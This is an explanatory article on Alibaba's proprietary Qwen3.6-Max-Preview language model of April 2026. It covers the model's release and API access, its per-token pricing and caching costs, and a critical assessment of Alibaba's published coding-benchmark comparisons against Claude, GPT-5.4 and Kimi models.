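# Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Alibaba's proprietary flagship model of April 2026

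## What Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was

Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, which the Chinese company Alibaba announced on April 20, 2026. Alibaba ran it on its own servers and offered it through a chat website and a paid programming interface, but not for download. Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, and 3.6 is the generation. Max is the largest tier of Alibaba's hosted models, above Plus and the faster Flash, and "Preview" meant a trial release. Alibaba has since launched a successor, Qwen3.7-Max, and *Qwen3.6 Max Preview*, a page by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, now lists the older model as deprecated.

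Alibaba, best known for e-commerce, rents out computing power and software through its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud. Developers can use the subsidiary's AI models on a platform called Model Studio in English and Bailian in Chinese. A research group called the Qwen Team develops the models and signed the April announcement. Alibaba also has a business unit called Qwen. In March 2026, the company gathered its AI work into a new group under its chief executive, Eddie Wu. Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026) lists Tongyi Laboratory and Qwen as separate units within that group. The laboratory builds the underlying models, while the Qwen unit builds a personal assistant for consumers, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy*.

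Outside China, developers know Qwen mostly for models they can download for free. In April 2026 Alibaba Cloud said that, by its own count, it had released more than 400 such models since 2023, that they had been downloaded over a billion times, and that other developers had made more than 200,000 models from them. A billion downloads means far fewer than a billion users, but the free models were used widely enough that a Qwen model nobody could download attracted comment.

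### The announcement

The Qwen Team's English post on Alibaba Cloud, *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*, presented the model as "an early preview of our next proprietary model". In Chinese coverage, Zhitong Finance's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview version* (2026) used "next-generation flagship model" in place of "next proprietary model". Both descriptions fit, as a flagship is the model that a company presents as its most capable at the time.

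In the post, Alibaba compared the new model mainly with Qwen3.6-Plus, which it had released 18 days earlier, and reported improvements in three areas. The largest improvement was in agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming job over many steps. The others were in world knowledge, the facts a model can produce without looking them up, and instruction following, such as returning an answer in exactly the format the user asked for. Alibaba also claimed the top score on six coding benchmarks, against rivals it had chosen.

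The Qwen Team added that it was still actively developing the model and expected later versions to do better. Test results from different dates may therefore come from different versions. Alibaba sold Plus and Flash under both a general name and a dated one, such as qwen3.6-plus-2026-04-02, which points to a fixed version. Max-Preview has only a general name in Qwen Cloud's *Model releases* (2026), the changelog of a site through which Alibaba has offered its models since March 31, 2026. A developer testing the model in June therefore had no dated name to use to request the version someone else had tested in April.

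### What "proprietary" meant

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what text the model produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, and train it further.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for download. Alibaba released one such model, Qwen3.6-27B, two days after announcing Max-Preview. The programmer Simon Willison tried it the same day and reported in *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) that the full download was 55.6 gigabytes, which works out to about two bytes for each of its 27 billion weights. He ran a compressed version of 16.8 gigabytes, which stores each weight in less space but with less precision. Alibaba cannot change or take back a copy of the model once someone has downloaded it.

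Some open-weight models are far too large to fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the open flagship of the previous generation, is an 807-gigabyte download, according to Willison. Alibaba usually calls its downloadable models "open source", but some people reserve that term for releases that also include the training data and code, so "open weights" is the safer description. Qwen (2026) states in its notes for developers that all of its open-weight models are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

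Max-Preview had closed weights. Users could send text to Alibaba's servers and get text back, but they could not download the model. Alibaba therefore controlled its price, any changes to it and how long it stayed available. Outsiders could ask the model questions and grade its answers, but they could not inspect its weights to count the parameters, and Artificial Analysis records that Alibaba did not disclose the number.

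### Tokens, reasoning and agents

Language models process text in tokens, short runs of characters that may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. A model might split "unweighted" into "un", "weight" and "ed". Companies charge for hosted models by the token, usually at a higher rate for the text the model produces than for the text the customer sends.

Max-Preview could handle up to 256,000 tokens in one request, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 384 A4 pages in 12-point Arial. This limit, called the context window, was the smallest among Alibaba's three hosted tiers of this generation, even though Max-Preview was the largest model. Alibaba Cloud's documentation pages *qwen3.6-plus* and *qwen3.6-flash* list a window of one million tokens for each of those cheaper models. Both also accepted images and video, whereas Max-Preview took only text.

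Max-Preview was a reasoning model, which means it wrote out intermediate steps before its final answer. Alibaba turned this "thinking mode" on by default. The sample program in the announcement prints the reasoning and then the answer as two separate streams of text. The reasoning can be much longer than the answer. For Plus, Alibaba's documentation lists a limit of 81,920 tokens of reasoning, which is more than 120 pages. Customers pay for the reasoning as output, so two models with the same price per token can cost very different amounts for the same job.

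Agentic coding multiplies the number of tokens again. When a programmer asks an ordinary chatbot to fix a bug in a large project, the chatbot suggests some code, and the programmer pastes it in and sees whether it works. In agentic coding, the model looks through the project's files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again until the tests pass. Alibaba Cloud (2026) described the same cycle of planning, testing and revising in its press release for Qwen3.6-Plus. The model cannot access files on its own, so a separate program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or Alibaba's Qwen Code, carries out each action and sends back the result.

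At every step, that program typically sends the model the growing record of the job. For agentic tasks, Alibaba recommended a setting that also keeps the model's earlier reasoning in that record. A long job can therefore fill much of the context window, and the customer may pay for the same early steps many times. Alibaba advertised Max-Preview primarily for this kind of work, so the size of its context window and the length of its output mattered more than they would have for a model used only for chat.

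### The Qwen3.6 family

Alibaba released five Qwen3.6 models within three weeks. The names of two of them give their sizes. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at any one time. Alibaba Cloud introduced it as a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into groups of weights ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. The computer must still keep all 35 billion parameters in memory, but it does only about as much arithmetic as it would for a 3-billion-parameter model. Qwen3.6-27B is dense, so every token passes through all 27 billion parameters. Its file is smaller, but it needs roughly nine times as much computation per token as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

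The dates below are Alibaba's own.

| Date (2026) | Model | How Alibaba offered it | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Hosted only | Text, images, video |
| April 16 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open weights, also hosted | Text, images, video |
| April 16 | Qwen3.6-Flash | Hosted version of 35B-A3B | Text, images, video |
| April 20 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Hosted only | Text |
| April 22 | Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights, also hosted from April 23 | Text, images, video |

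Other accounts give different dates for some of these, usually because Alibaba published its announcements before the hosted service was ready. The dates differ most for Flash. Alibaba's changelog lists it on April 16, and the fixed version has that date in its name. But the launch post for 35B-A3B described the hosted service as "coming soon", and CnTechPost's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to rival larger AI models in coding* (2026) still reported it as forthcoming on April 17. APIYI's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Flash live (Aliyun official relay)* (2026) shows that a reseller added Flash and Max-Preview to its catalogue only on April 27, so anyone who relies on that listing will place Flash last in the series. The discrepancies for the open models are smaller. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* dates 35B-A3B to April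 17, three days before Max-Preview, while Alibaba gives April 16. The weights for 27B came out on April 22, and the changelog records the model on the hosted service on April 23.

Alibaba told developers that they could download 35B-A3B or call the same model on Model Studio as qwen3.6-flash. The hosted version added features including web search and the million-token window. Plus and Max-Preview were therefore the only members of the family whose weights Alibaba did not release. The company had signalled this on April 2, when it promised the open-source community "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes".

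Alibaba released the small models openly and kept Max-Preview closed. Its changelog describes Max-Preview as the largest closed model of the series but doesn't give a parameter count. Size would have been a poor guide to ability anyway. In Alibaba's own tests, reported in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, the 27-billion-parameter model beat the previous generation's 397-billion-parameter flagship on every major coding benchmark.

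### Three questions about the model

Because Max-Preview's weights are closed, its capability can only be judged by what it did when people used it. Alibaba, Artificial Analysis, academic researchers and ordinary users all reported results, under different conditions and with different interests in the outcome.

A customer's bill for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview depended on the price per token and the number of tokens the model used, including reasoning that the customer may never have read.

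Whether Max-Preview's closed weights marked a change for Alibaba depends a good deal on which earlier Qwen model it is compared with. Alibaba had sold closed models before, including Qwen3-Max, which *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* describes as a closed-weights model. But in February 2026, two months before Max-Preview, the company had published the weights of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, so people understandably saw the closed release as a change.

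## How developers reached the model and what it cost

Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on its chat website, Qwen Studio. Developers and their coding agents used the Model Studio API, which lets a program send text to a hosted model and receive its answer.

### When the API opened

Visitors to Qwen Studio could try the model on April 20, 2026, the day it was announced. The API's opening date is less clear. In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud asked developers to "stand by until we are fully ready", but the next paragraph describes the model as available through Model Studio. The Qwen Team may have written the second passage for the day the service opened and published it early.

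Press reports differ in the same way. CnTechPost, relying on the company, reported on April 20 that the model was already on Model Studio, while Zhitong Finance reported that it would be.

The API probably opened between April 20 and April 24. The April 24 version of Alibaba Cloud's customer guide, *Models*, lists qwen3.6-max-preview with its limits and supported features, and recommends it for some uses. Resellers, which pass customers' requests on to Alibaba, came slightly later. APIYI announced the model on April 27. A price catalogue called AI Model Matrix gives that day as the release date, but it is more likely when resale began.

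The same guide recommends the cheaper Qwen3.6-Plus for coding agents such as Claude Code, even though Alibaba had advertised Max-Preview mainly for agentic coding. It cites Plus's balance of performance and cost, its support for tools and its million-token context window. The guide suggests Max-Preview to customers who need the strongest reasoning, but warns that it costs more.

### What a request contained

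To use the API, a developer created a key identifying the paying account and chose a server address. The sample program in the launch post lists addresses in Beijing, Singapore and Virginia, and defaults to Singapore. Each request carried the key, the model's name, settings and a list of messages. When the model worked as an agent, that list held the instructions, the model's earlier replies and the results of the commands in those replies.

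Alibaba accepted requests in formats that OpenAI and Anthropic had designed for their own models. The sample program uses OpenAI's Python library. A developer with a working program for an OpenAI model could try Max-Preview by changing the address, the key and the model name, and adding any settings specific to Qwen. Similarly, the Anthropic format let developers use Max-Preview in coding tools built around Claude.

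Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* explains that one of those settings, enable_thinking, makes the model reason before replying when set to true and reply directly when set to false. Developers could also limit the reasoning with thinking_budget, which Qianwen describes in a guide for the Qwen developer platform as the number of tokens after which the model stops reasoning and answers. The setting works with all Qwen reasoning models from Qwen3 onward, but only in some request formats.

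The reply arrived in small pieces as the model wrote it. The reasoning and the answer came in separate fields, so a program could show the answer to a user and hide or store the reasoning. To call a tool, the model returned the tool's name and inputs. With thinking on, it also produced reasoning before each tool call.

Alibaba recommended a setting called preserve_thinking for keeping the reasoning from all earlier turns in the conversation. The sample program includes the setting but leaves it inactive.

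An agent looking for a bug might reason at its third step that the fault can't be in the code that reads files, because a test file loads correctly, and open the network code instead. Without that reasoning, the context later shows that the model opened the network code but not why. The model may work out the reason again, or it may go back and search the file reader. With preserve_thinking on, the reasoning stays in the context.

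However, the customer pays for the old reasoning again, as input, in every later request. If each of 20 steps produces 1,500 tokens of reasoning, resending it adds 285,000 input tokens over the job. At Max-Preview's lower rate that costs about $0.37, the same as 47,500 output tokens. The whole job contains only 30,000 tokens of reasoning, so preventing repeated reasoning could not save enough to cover the cost. Unless a caching discount made the resent text cheaper, the setting would have to save the agent whole steps or improve the result to be worth using.

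### Limits, and some pages that get them wrong

Besides the 256k context window, Alibaba Cloud lists a maximum output of 64k tokens for Max-Preview and a thinking budget of up to 128k. Some resellers give figures that look more exact. WaveSpeedAI, for example, lists *qwen/qwen3.6-max-preview* with a window of 262,144 tokens (256 × 1,024) and a maximum output of 65,536 (64 × 1,024).

The thinking budget is larger than the output limit, which makes sense only if Alibaba counted the two separately. The same guide has a note for some other companies' models that the output figure includes reasoning, but no such note for Max-Preview. A single reply could therefore run to about 192,000 tokens and cost roughly $1.50, most of it for reasoning. Few replies would come close to that length, but a developer who set no thinking budget risked being charged that much.

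Resellers could also set their own defaults. EmpirioLabs accepted requests for up to 65,536 output tokens but limited output to 4,096 if the customer didn't specify a maximum. A customer who overlooked this could get long answers cut short and wrongly blame the model.

Several websites list capabilities that Max-Preview did not have. Automatio describes a "massive 1-million-token context window" that can take in entire code repositories, and CloudPrice lists image input and calls the model "vision-capable". Both descriptions fit Qwen3.6-Plus, which may be the source of the errors. LLM Gateway's *Qwen3.6 Max Preview* correctly describes the model as text-only. This limit affected even programming, because an agent building a web page with Max-Preview could read the page's code but could not check a screenshot for a misplaced button.

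Max-Preview also lacked some features of the cheaper models. It could call tools that a developer supplied and return answers as valid JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. But Alibaba's built-in tools, such as web search and a code interpreter, are marked as unsupported in the company's guide. The model was not available in the Coding Plan, Alibaba's subscription for programmers, or for batch processing, which is slower but half the price.

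### The price per token

Alibaba charged more per token for long requests. The table gives the standard prices per million tokens from the September 2026 version of Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, which quotes the Singapore prices in yuan. These convert to the round dollar amounts below at about 7.49 yuan to the dollar.

| Input tokens in one request | Singapore: input / output | Beijing: input / output |
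|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 | $1.30 / $7.80 | CNY 9 / CNY 54 |
| 128,001 to 256,000 | $2.00 / $12.00 | CNY 15 / CNY 90 |

The higher price applied to the entire request, not just the part above 128,000 tokens. An input of exactly 128,000 tokens cost about $0.17 in Singapore, and one more token raised that to about $0.26. The output price rose by the same 54%. Developers therefore had a good reason to shorten or summarise an agent's record as it approached the threshold.

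Other websites list slightly different prices, apparently mostly because of discounts and currency conversion. AI Model Matrix lists $1.04 for input and $6.24 for output. LLM Gateway shows the same prices as a 20% discount from $1.30 and $7.80, so AI Model Matrix probably recorded the discounted price as the normal one. APIYI's $1.28 and $7.68 match Alibaba's Beijing prices at about 7.03 yuan to the dollar, and its price for Qwen3.6-Flash fits the same exchange rate. APIYI published its figures in April, so Alibaba's Beijing price for short requests was probably the same in September as at launch.

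New customers in Beijing also received a million free tokens, valid for 90 days. Customers in other regions got none.

### Caching and the cost of a session

When an agent resends text, Alibaba can use caching to reuse the stored results of processing it, and charge less for that part. The new request must match an earlier one from the beginning. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's *Context cache*, if the system has stored "ABCD", the request "ABE" can reuse "AB", but the request "BCD" can reuse nothing. A program that puts the current time at the top of every request therefore loses almost all the benefit.

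Alibaba offers two kinds of caching. Implicit caching is automatic. Text that the system recognises costs 20% of the normal input price, but Alibaba does not guarantee that the system will recognise even identical text. With explicit caching, the developer marks the text to be stored. Storing it costs 125% of the normal price and each reuse costs 10%. The stored copy expires after five minutes without reuse.

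These are Alibaba's general rules from March 2026, a month before Max-Preview's release. The reseller MuleRouter lists the same percentages specifically for Max-Preview. LLM Gateway's list price of $0.13 per million cached tokens is also a tenth of the normal rate, which matches the rate for explicit caching. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* does not include Max-Preview in its current list of models with explicit caching, but Alibaba had also removed the model from its price list by late November, so the omission is weak evidence about what customers could use earlier in the year.

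For example, an agent might make 20 calls, each with 2,000 output tokens and 60,000 input tokens, 50,000 of which are the same every time. At the Singapore prices, the 1.2 million input tokens would cost $1.56 and the 40,000 output tokens about $0.31, for a total of $1.87. If implicit caching worked in each of the last 19 calls, 950,000 of the input tokens would cost a fifth of the usual price and the total would fall to about $0.88.

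With caching, output makes up about a third of the bill, up from a sixth. If the model wrote 8,000 tokens per call instead of 2,000, the cached session would cost about $1.82, nearly as much as the original session without caching. Customers' bills therefore depended heavily on how many tokens Max-Preview tended to write, which Artificial Analysis measured.

Long sessions may save less than this because the cache is short-lived. An explicit cache can expire while an agent runs a ten-minute test suite or waits for a programmer to read its proposed change. Implicit caching has no fixed lifetime, since Alibaba periodically clears unused data. The next table shows how cache misses affect the same 20-call session.

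| Caching in the 20-call session | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | $1.87 |
| Implicit, reused in all 19 later calls | $0.88 |
| Implicit, reused in 14 of 19 | $1.14 |
| Explicit, reused in all 19 later calls | $0.78 |
| Explicit, reused in 14 of 19 | $1.15 |
| Explicit, never reused | $2.20 |

The objection is sound, but it applies more to long pauses between calls than to long sessions. An agent that makes a call every minute can keep an explicit cache active for hours, because each reuse renews it for another five minutes. A single reuse recovers the extra cost of storing the text. An agent that pauses often may do better with implicit caching, which costs nothing extra when it fails.

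Explicit caching can also miss stored text in agentic work. Alibaba's system searches back through at most 20 blocks of content from each marker, and an agent that runs many tools at once can add more than that between calls. Some coding tools place the markers automatically. According to Alibaba Cloud, OpenCode, a program for running coding agents, marks the opening instructions and the latest message when it connects through the Anthropic format.

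The example also keeps every request at 60,000 tokens, whereas an agent's record usually grows. Suppose the first request has 20,000 input tokens, each later one adds 8,000, and the model still writes 2,000 tokens per call. The fifteenth request passes the 128,000-token threshold. Without caching, the 20 calls cost about $3.50, more than half of it for the last six. If implicit caching covered all the repeated text, the total would be about $1.20.

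Caching also makes preserve_thinking cheaper. In the earlier example, the resent reasoning would cost about $0.10 instead of $0.37 if Alibaba charged the full input price the first time each piece was resent and a fifth of that price afterward.

### Compared with other models

Qwen3-Max-Thinking was the reasoning version of Alibaba's previous Max model. It appears in Alibaba's price list as qwen3-max-2026-01-23. A notice to users at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) links the two names by referring readers to the Qwen3-Max-Thinking announcement for details of the dated version.

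In Singapore, the older model had three price levels. Alibaba Cloud gives them in dollars for Qwen3-Max, and the September list has the same yuan prices for the January version. Per million tokens, input cost $1.20 and output $6 for requests of up to 32,000 input tokens, $2.40 and $12 up to 128,000, and $3 and $15 above that. Max-Preview was therefore slightly more expensive for short requests and considerably cheaper for long ones. Agents typically send long requests, so most would have cost less to run on the newer model if both used the same number of tokens.

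In Beijing, the older model was cheaper at every request length. For requests between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, it cost CNY 4 for input and CNY 16 for output, compared with CNY 9 and CNY 54 for Max-Preview. The credits PolyU charged users in March rose with request length in the same proportions as Alibaba's Beijing prices, which suggests that the low prices were already in place before Max-Preview appeared. Max-Preview was therefore a price cut or a price rise depending on where the customer bought it.

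The 20-call session makes the difference easier to see. These totals assume no caching and the same number of tokens for each model.

| Model | Singapore | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | $1.87 | CNY 12.96 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | $3.36 | CNY 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | $0.72 | CNY 2.88 |

Plus was the more obvious alternative for most customers because it belonged to the same generation and had a larger context window. Max-Preview cost 2.6 times as much as Plus in Singapore and 4.5 times as much in Beijing. Developers would have needed to see a clear improvement on their own work to justify the higher price, which helps explain why Alibaba advised starting with Plus.

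Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is harder to compare on price because its weights are open, so any company with suitable hardware can host it and set its own rates. For the 20-call session without caching, a host would be cheaper than Max-Preview in Singapore if it charged less than $1.87 in total for 1.2 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. Because the session has 30 times as many input tokens as output tokens, a host's input price matters far more than its output price, unless Kimi's replies are much longer.

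Alibaba was one of those hosts. Its April guide lists Kimi K2.6 for customers in mainland China with the same 256k window as Max-Preview, a higher output limit of 96k and a lower thinking budget of 80k. The Coding Plan included Kimi but not Max-Preview, so subscribers could use a competitor's model under their plan but had to pay separately for Alibaba's flagship.

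## Alibaba's own benchmark results

When Alibaba announced Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, it published benchmark scores comparing the model with Qwen3.6-Plus and a few rivals. Alibaba Cloud claimed that the model ranked first on six coding benchmarks. SciCode, SkillsBench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 came from outside the company, and Alibaba built the other two, QwenClawBench and QwenWebBench.

### The launch table

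Alibaba's post shows the table as an image, so other websites had to copy the figures and made some mistakes. The rivals in the table include Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The reconstruction below draws on several sources. Alibaba gave most of the gains over Plus in the text of its post. On launch day, a reader on the programmers' forum Hacker News copied out Max-Preview's scores on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. An article on the blogging site DEV Community gives two of the scores for Plus. Claude's scores come from the model card, or technical description, that Alibaba published with Qwen3.6-27B two days after the launch, and a copy is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The launch table may have had slightly different figures for Claude.

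| Benchmark | Max-Preview | Qwen3.6-Plus | Gain over Plus | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.3 | – | – | 57.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4 | 61.6 | +3.8 | 59.3 |
| SkillsBench | 55.6 | 45.7 | +9.9 | 45.3 |
| SciCode | – | – | +6.3 | – |
| QwenClawBench | – | – | – | 52.3 |
| QwenWebBench | 1558 | 1501.7 | +56.3 | 1536 |
| NL2Repo | – | – | +5.0 | 43.2 |
| SuperGPQA | – | – | +2.3 | 70.6 |
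| QwenChineseBench | – | – | +5.3 | – |
| ToolcallFormatIFBench | – | – | +2.8 | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. QwenWebBench results are ratings like those used in chess, and the other tests are scored out of 100.

The SkillsBench score of 55.6 is a calculation, and two methods give the same result. Build Fast with AI, an AI training company that reviewed the model on April 21, reported a lead of 10.3 points over Claude, whose score on the 27B card is 45.3. The website Hackermouse lists the successor, Qwen3.7-Max, at 59.2, up 13.5 points on "Qwen 3.6". That almost certainly means Plus, because Hackermouse also reports a rise of more than 12 points to 60.8 on another test, MCPMark, where Plus had scored 48.2. Plus would then have scored 45.7 on SkillsBench, and adding Alibaba's stated gain of 9.9 points again gives 55.6 for Max-Preview.

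Build Fast with AI reports that GLM-5.1 scored 63.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 1.9 points behind Max-Preview. Its SWE-bench Pro figures are less reliable. It lists Max-Preview at 58.4 and GLM-5.1 at 56.6, but Max-Preview's launch-day figure was 57.3, so the company may have assigned scores to the wrong models.

### What the six benchmarks measured

An agentic benchmark tests a model together with its harness, the separate program that carries out its commands. Alibaba described its harnesses in notes to the tables for Plus and 27B, one published before Max-Preview and the other after. Both tables list the same settings for SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, so Alibaba very probably used them for Max-Preview too.

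**SWE-bench Pro** comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Each task gives the model the code of a real software project and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. The model edits the code, and the grader runs tests that the model has not seen. A task counts as solved if the edited code passes the tests for the requested change and doesn't break anything that worked before. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

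Alibaba ran the benchmark in its own harness, which let the model enter commands and edit files, with a context window of 200,000 tokens. Alibaba Cloud said in the Plus post that it had corrected some "problematic tasks" and tested every model in the table on the corrected version. Correcting tasks is reasonable, since a faulty test can reject a correct solution, and using the same version for every model keeps the comparison within the table fair. But Alibaba's notes don't identify the corrected tasks, and scores on this version aren't strictly comparable with scores on the original.

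Max-Preview led Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.2 points on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's public version has 731 tasks, so that is a difference of one or two tasks. Another run could easily have reversed the order.

**Terminal-Bench 2.0**, from researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. It might have to compile an old program, repair a broken server or recover data from a damaged file. Each task runs in a sealed environment, and when the model finishes, tests check the environment's final state, not the commands the model used.

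Alibaba used Terminus-2, a simple agent that gives the model little more than a terminal, and Harbor, a program that sets up the environments and runs the tests. It allowed three hours per task, 32 processors and 48 gigabytes of memory, and averaged five runs. These limits affect the score. In three hours, for example, a model can wait for a slow compilation or recover from a bad first attempt, but both would be failures under a shorter limit.

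**SkillsBench**, organised by the company BenchFlow, tests whether agents can use "skills". A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that explains how to do a particular kind of job, such as filling in a certain type of spreadsheet. The tasks cover office work, science and programming, and automatic checks determine whether the result is correct. Testers can run the tasks with or without the skills, which can change the scores a lot. Alibaba doesn't say in its notes which it did.

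Alibaba ran the models in the coding agent OpenCode and again averaged five runs. It used 78 tasks, leaving out those that depend on outside online services. But it took Claude's score in the Plus table from the benchmark's official leaderboard, which covers 87 tasks. The later 27B card doesn't mention the leaderboard, so Alibaba may have retested Claude by then.

If it had not, the 10.3-point lead compares results on different sets of tasks, but that difference could not account for the whole lead. Claude's score of 45.3 on 87 tasks means it solved about 39. Even if it had failed all nine of the tasks that Alibaba left out, it would have solved about 50.5% of the other 78, still five points below Max-Preview. A different harness could explain some of the remaining gap.

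**SciCode** is a set of programming problems that academic scientists made from research calculations in fields such as physics, chemistry and biology. It has 80 main problems, divided into 338 smaller steps. A model might have to write one function that sets up a grid of particles, another that computes the forces between them and a third that moves the particles forward in time. The grader runs each function and compares its output with that of a scientist's solution. Testers can report the share of steps that a model got right or the share of whole problems, which is much lower.

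Alibaba listed SciCode under agentic coding, but the standard benchmark doesn't require an agent. The model writes the functions one after another, without searching through files or running tests. Alibaba's notes for 27B include no SciCode settings, so it is unclear which of the two scores Alibaba reported.

**QwenClawBench** tests models as "Claw" agents, named after OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out jobs with a user's files and apps. Alibaba says the tasks follow a "real-user distribution", meaning their mix resembles what people ask such agents to do. The company calls the benchmark internal in its earlier card for 35B-A3B, copied in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*. It published the context window and randomness setting it used, but didn't explain in either set of notes how it scored the results.

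QwenClawBench also separates strong models from weak ones poorly. On the 27B card, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.3 and the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 52.6. Five of the six models on the card are within 1.6 points of each other. On Claw-Eval, another test of the same kind of agent, Claude leads the same small model by about eight points. Either QwenClawBench suits Qwen models particularly well or it misses most of what makes Claude better elsewhere. A top score on it is therefore weak evidence that Max-Preview was the best model for this work.

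**QwenWebBench** is an internal Alibaba test of front-end programming, the part of a website or app that users see. The models receive requests in English or Chinese in seven categories, including games, data charts, animation and 3D graphics. A program opens each result as a browser would, and an AI model that can process images judges both the code and how the page looks. Alibaba didn't name the judge on the card, which matters because a judge can favour a certain style, and a developer that tests its models against the same judge for months may end up training them to produce that style.

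The judgements produce ratings, and only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful. On the usual scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a 22-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5, Max-Preview would therefore win only about 53% of the time.

Several accounts describe this as Max-Preview's biggest win. *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview Challenges GPT-5.4 on Agentic Coding* (Rowe, 2026) and Build Fast with AI both give Claude Opus 4.5 a rating of 1182, which would put Max-Preview 376 points ahead, enough to win 90% of comparisons. But Alibaba's 27B card lists Claude at 1536, and a rating of 1182 would put it below the open model Gemma4-31B, at 1197. Alibaba may have recalculated the ratings between the two tables, but more likely someone misread the image and others repeated the number.

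### The rivals that were missing

The most common complaint on Hacker News was that Alibaba had compared its model with an older version of Claude, although Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Not all commenters expected Alibaba to include 4.7, which had come out only days earlier, but 4.6 had been available for some time. One wrote that the choice made it hard to take some of the comparisons "in good faith". Another found it odd that the table included GLM-5.1 but no OpenAI model.

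Alibaba had a decent reason to stay with Opus 4.5. It also used that model in its tables for Plus and 27B, so readers could compare all three Qwen models against the same reference. Testing a newer Claude properly would also have taken time and money. But Alibaba could have added a published score for Opus 4.6, just as it had copied a Claude score from a public leaderboard for the Plus table.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Max-Preview scored 65.4, which put it 6.1 points ahead of Opus 4.5. A comparison with Opus 4.6 would have shown a tie, since Anthropic's own result for that model was also 65.4, according to Build Fast with AI.

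The Claude model in Alibaba's table, Opus 4.5, was well behind Opus 4.7, the best one available. Anthropic reported about 64 for Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro and about 69 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, both above Max-Preview's scores. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of bug-fixing tasks, Anthropic reported 87.6 for Opus 4.7, while Alibaba lists 80.9 for Opus 4.5.

Rowe gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a score of 57.7 on SWE-bench Pro, slightly above Max-Preview's 57.3. Rowe's article should be read with some care, since it mistakenly gives Max-Preview the parameter counts of the much smaller 35B-A3B. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI reported about 75 for GPT-5.4, nearly ten points more than Max-Preview. The next table adds the other published scores on the two benchmarks for which outside companies also reported results.

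| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 64 | about 69 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | about 75 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 57.3 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from Alibaba's card | 57.1 | 59.3 |

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 with open weights on the same day as Max-Preview and reported higher scores on both tests. Alibaba could hardly have included a model that came out that day in its comparison, but its "top score" on each test was not the highest that any company had published.

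Kimi was also cheaper. The Hacker News reader who compared the two models gave Moonshot's prices as $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. At those prices, the earlier 20-call session would cost $1.30 without caching, compared with $1.87 for Max-Preview in Singapore, if both models used the same number of tokens. A customer judging only by these two benchmarks and price would still have had little reason to choose Max-Preview.

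Kimi's leads of 1.3 and 1.4 points, however, are too small to show that it was better at programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each of the 89 tasks is worth about 1.1 points, so Kimi was ahead by little more than one task. On SWE-bench Pro, it was ahead by nine or ten tasks out of 731, if Moonshot used the full public set. A different set of equally difficult tasks could have put either model ahead.

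Alibaba and Moonshot also ran their own tests. Alibaba had corrected some SWE-bench Pro tasks, which may raise scores if those tasks had wrongly rejected good solutions. Moonshot's 58.6 would be the more impressive result if the company used the original tasks, but less impressive if its harness gave the model better tools or more attempts.

Claude's scores show how much such differences can matter. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 and did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but its listed score on SWE-bench Pro is 53.4, while Alibaba measured Opus 4.5 at 57.1. Alibaba's use of corrected tasks and a different harness is a more likely cause than a decline in Claude's ability to fix software. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the one between Max-Preview and Kimi or GPT-5.4 on this benchmark, so these scores are weak evidence for ranking the three. Opus 4.7's lead of about seven points is harder to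 attribute to test conditions.

Harnesses can have this effect even when the tasks are identical. Suppose a bug is in a 5,000-line file. One harness has a search tool that finds the relevant function, while another prints the whole file, which fills much of the context window. The same model may fix the bug in the first harness and run out of space in the second. The DEV Community article similarly treats Plus's results as measurements of the model and its agent loop together. This is not necessarily a defect for developers, who also use the model through a harness, but their harness will rarely be the one that produced the published score.

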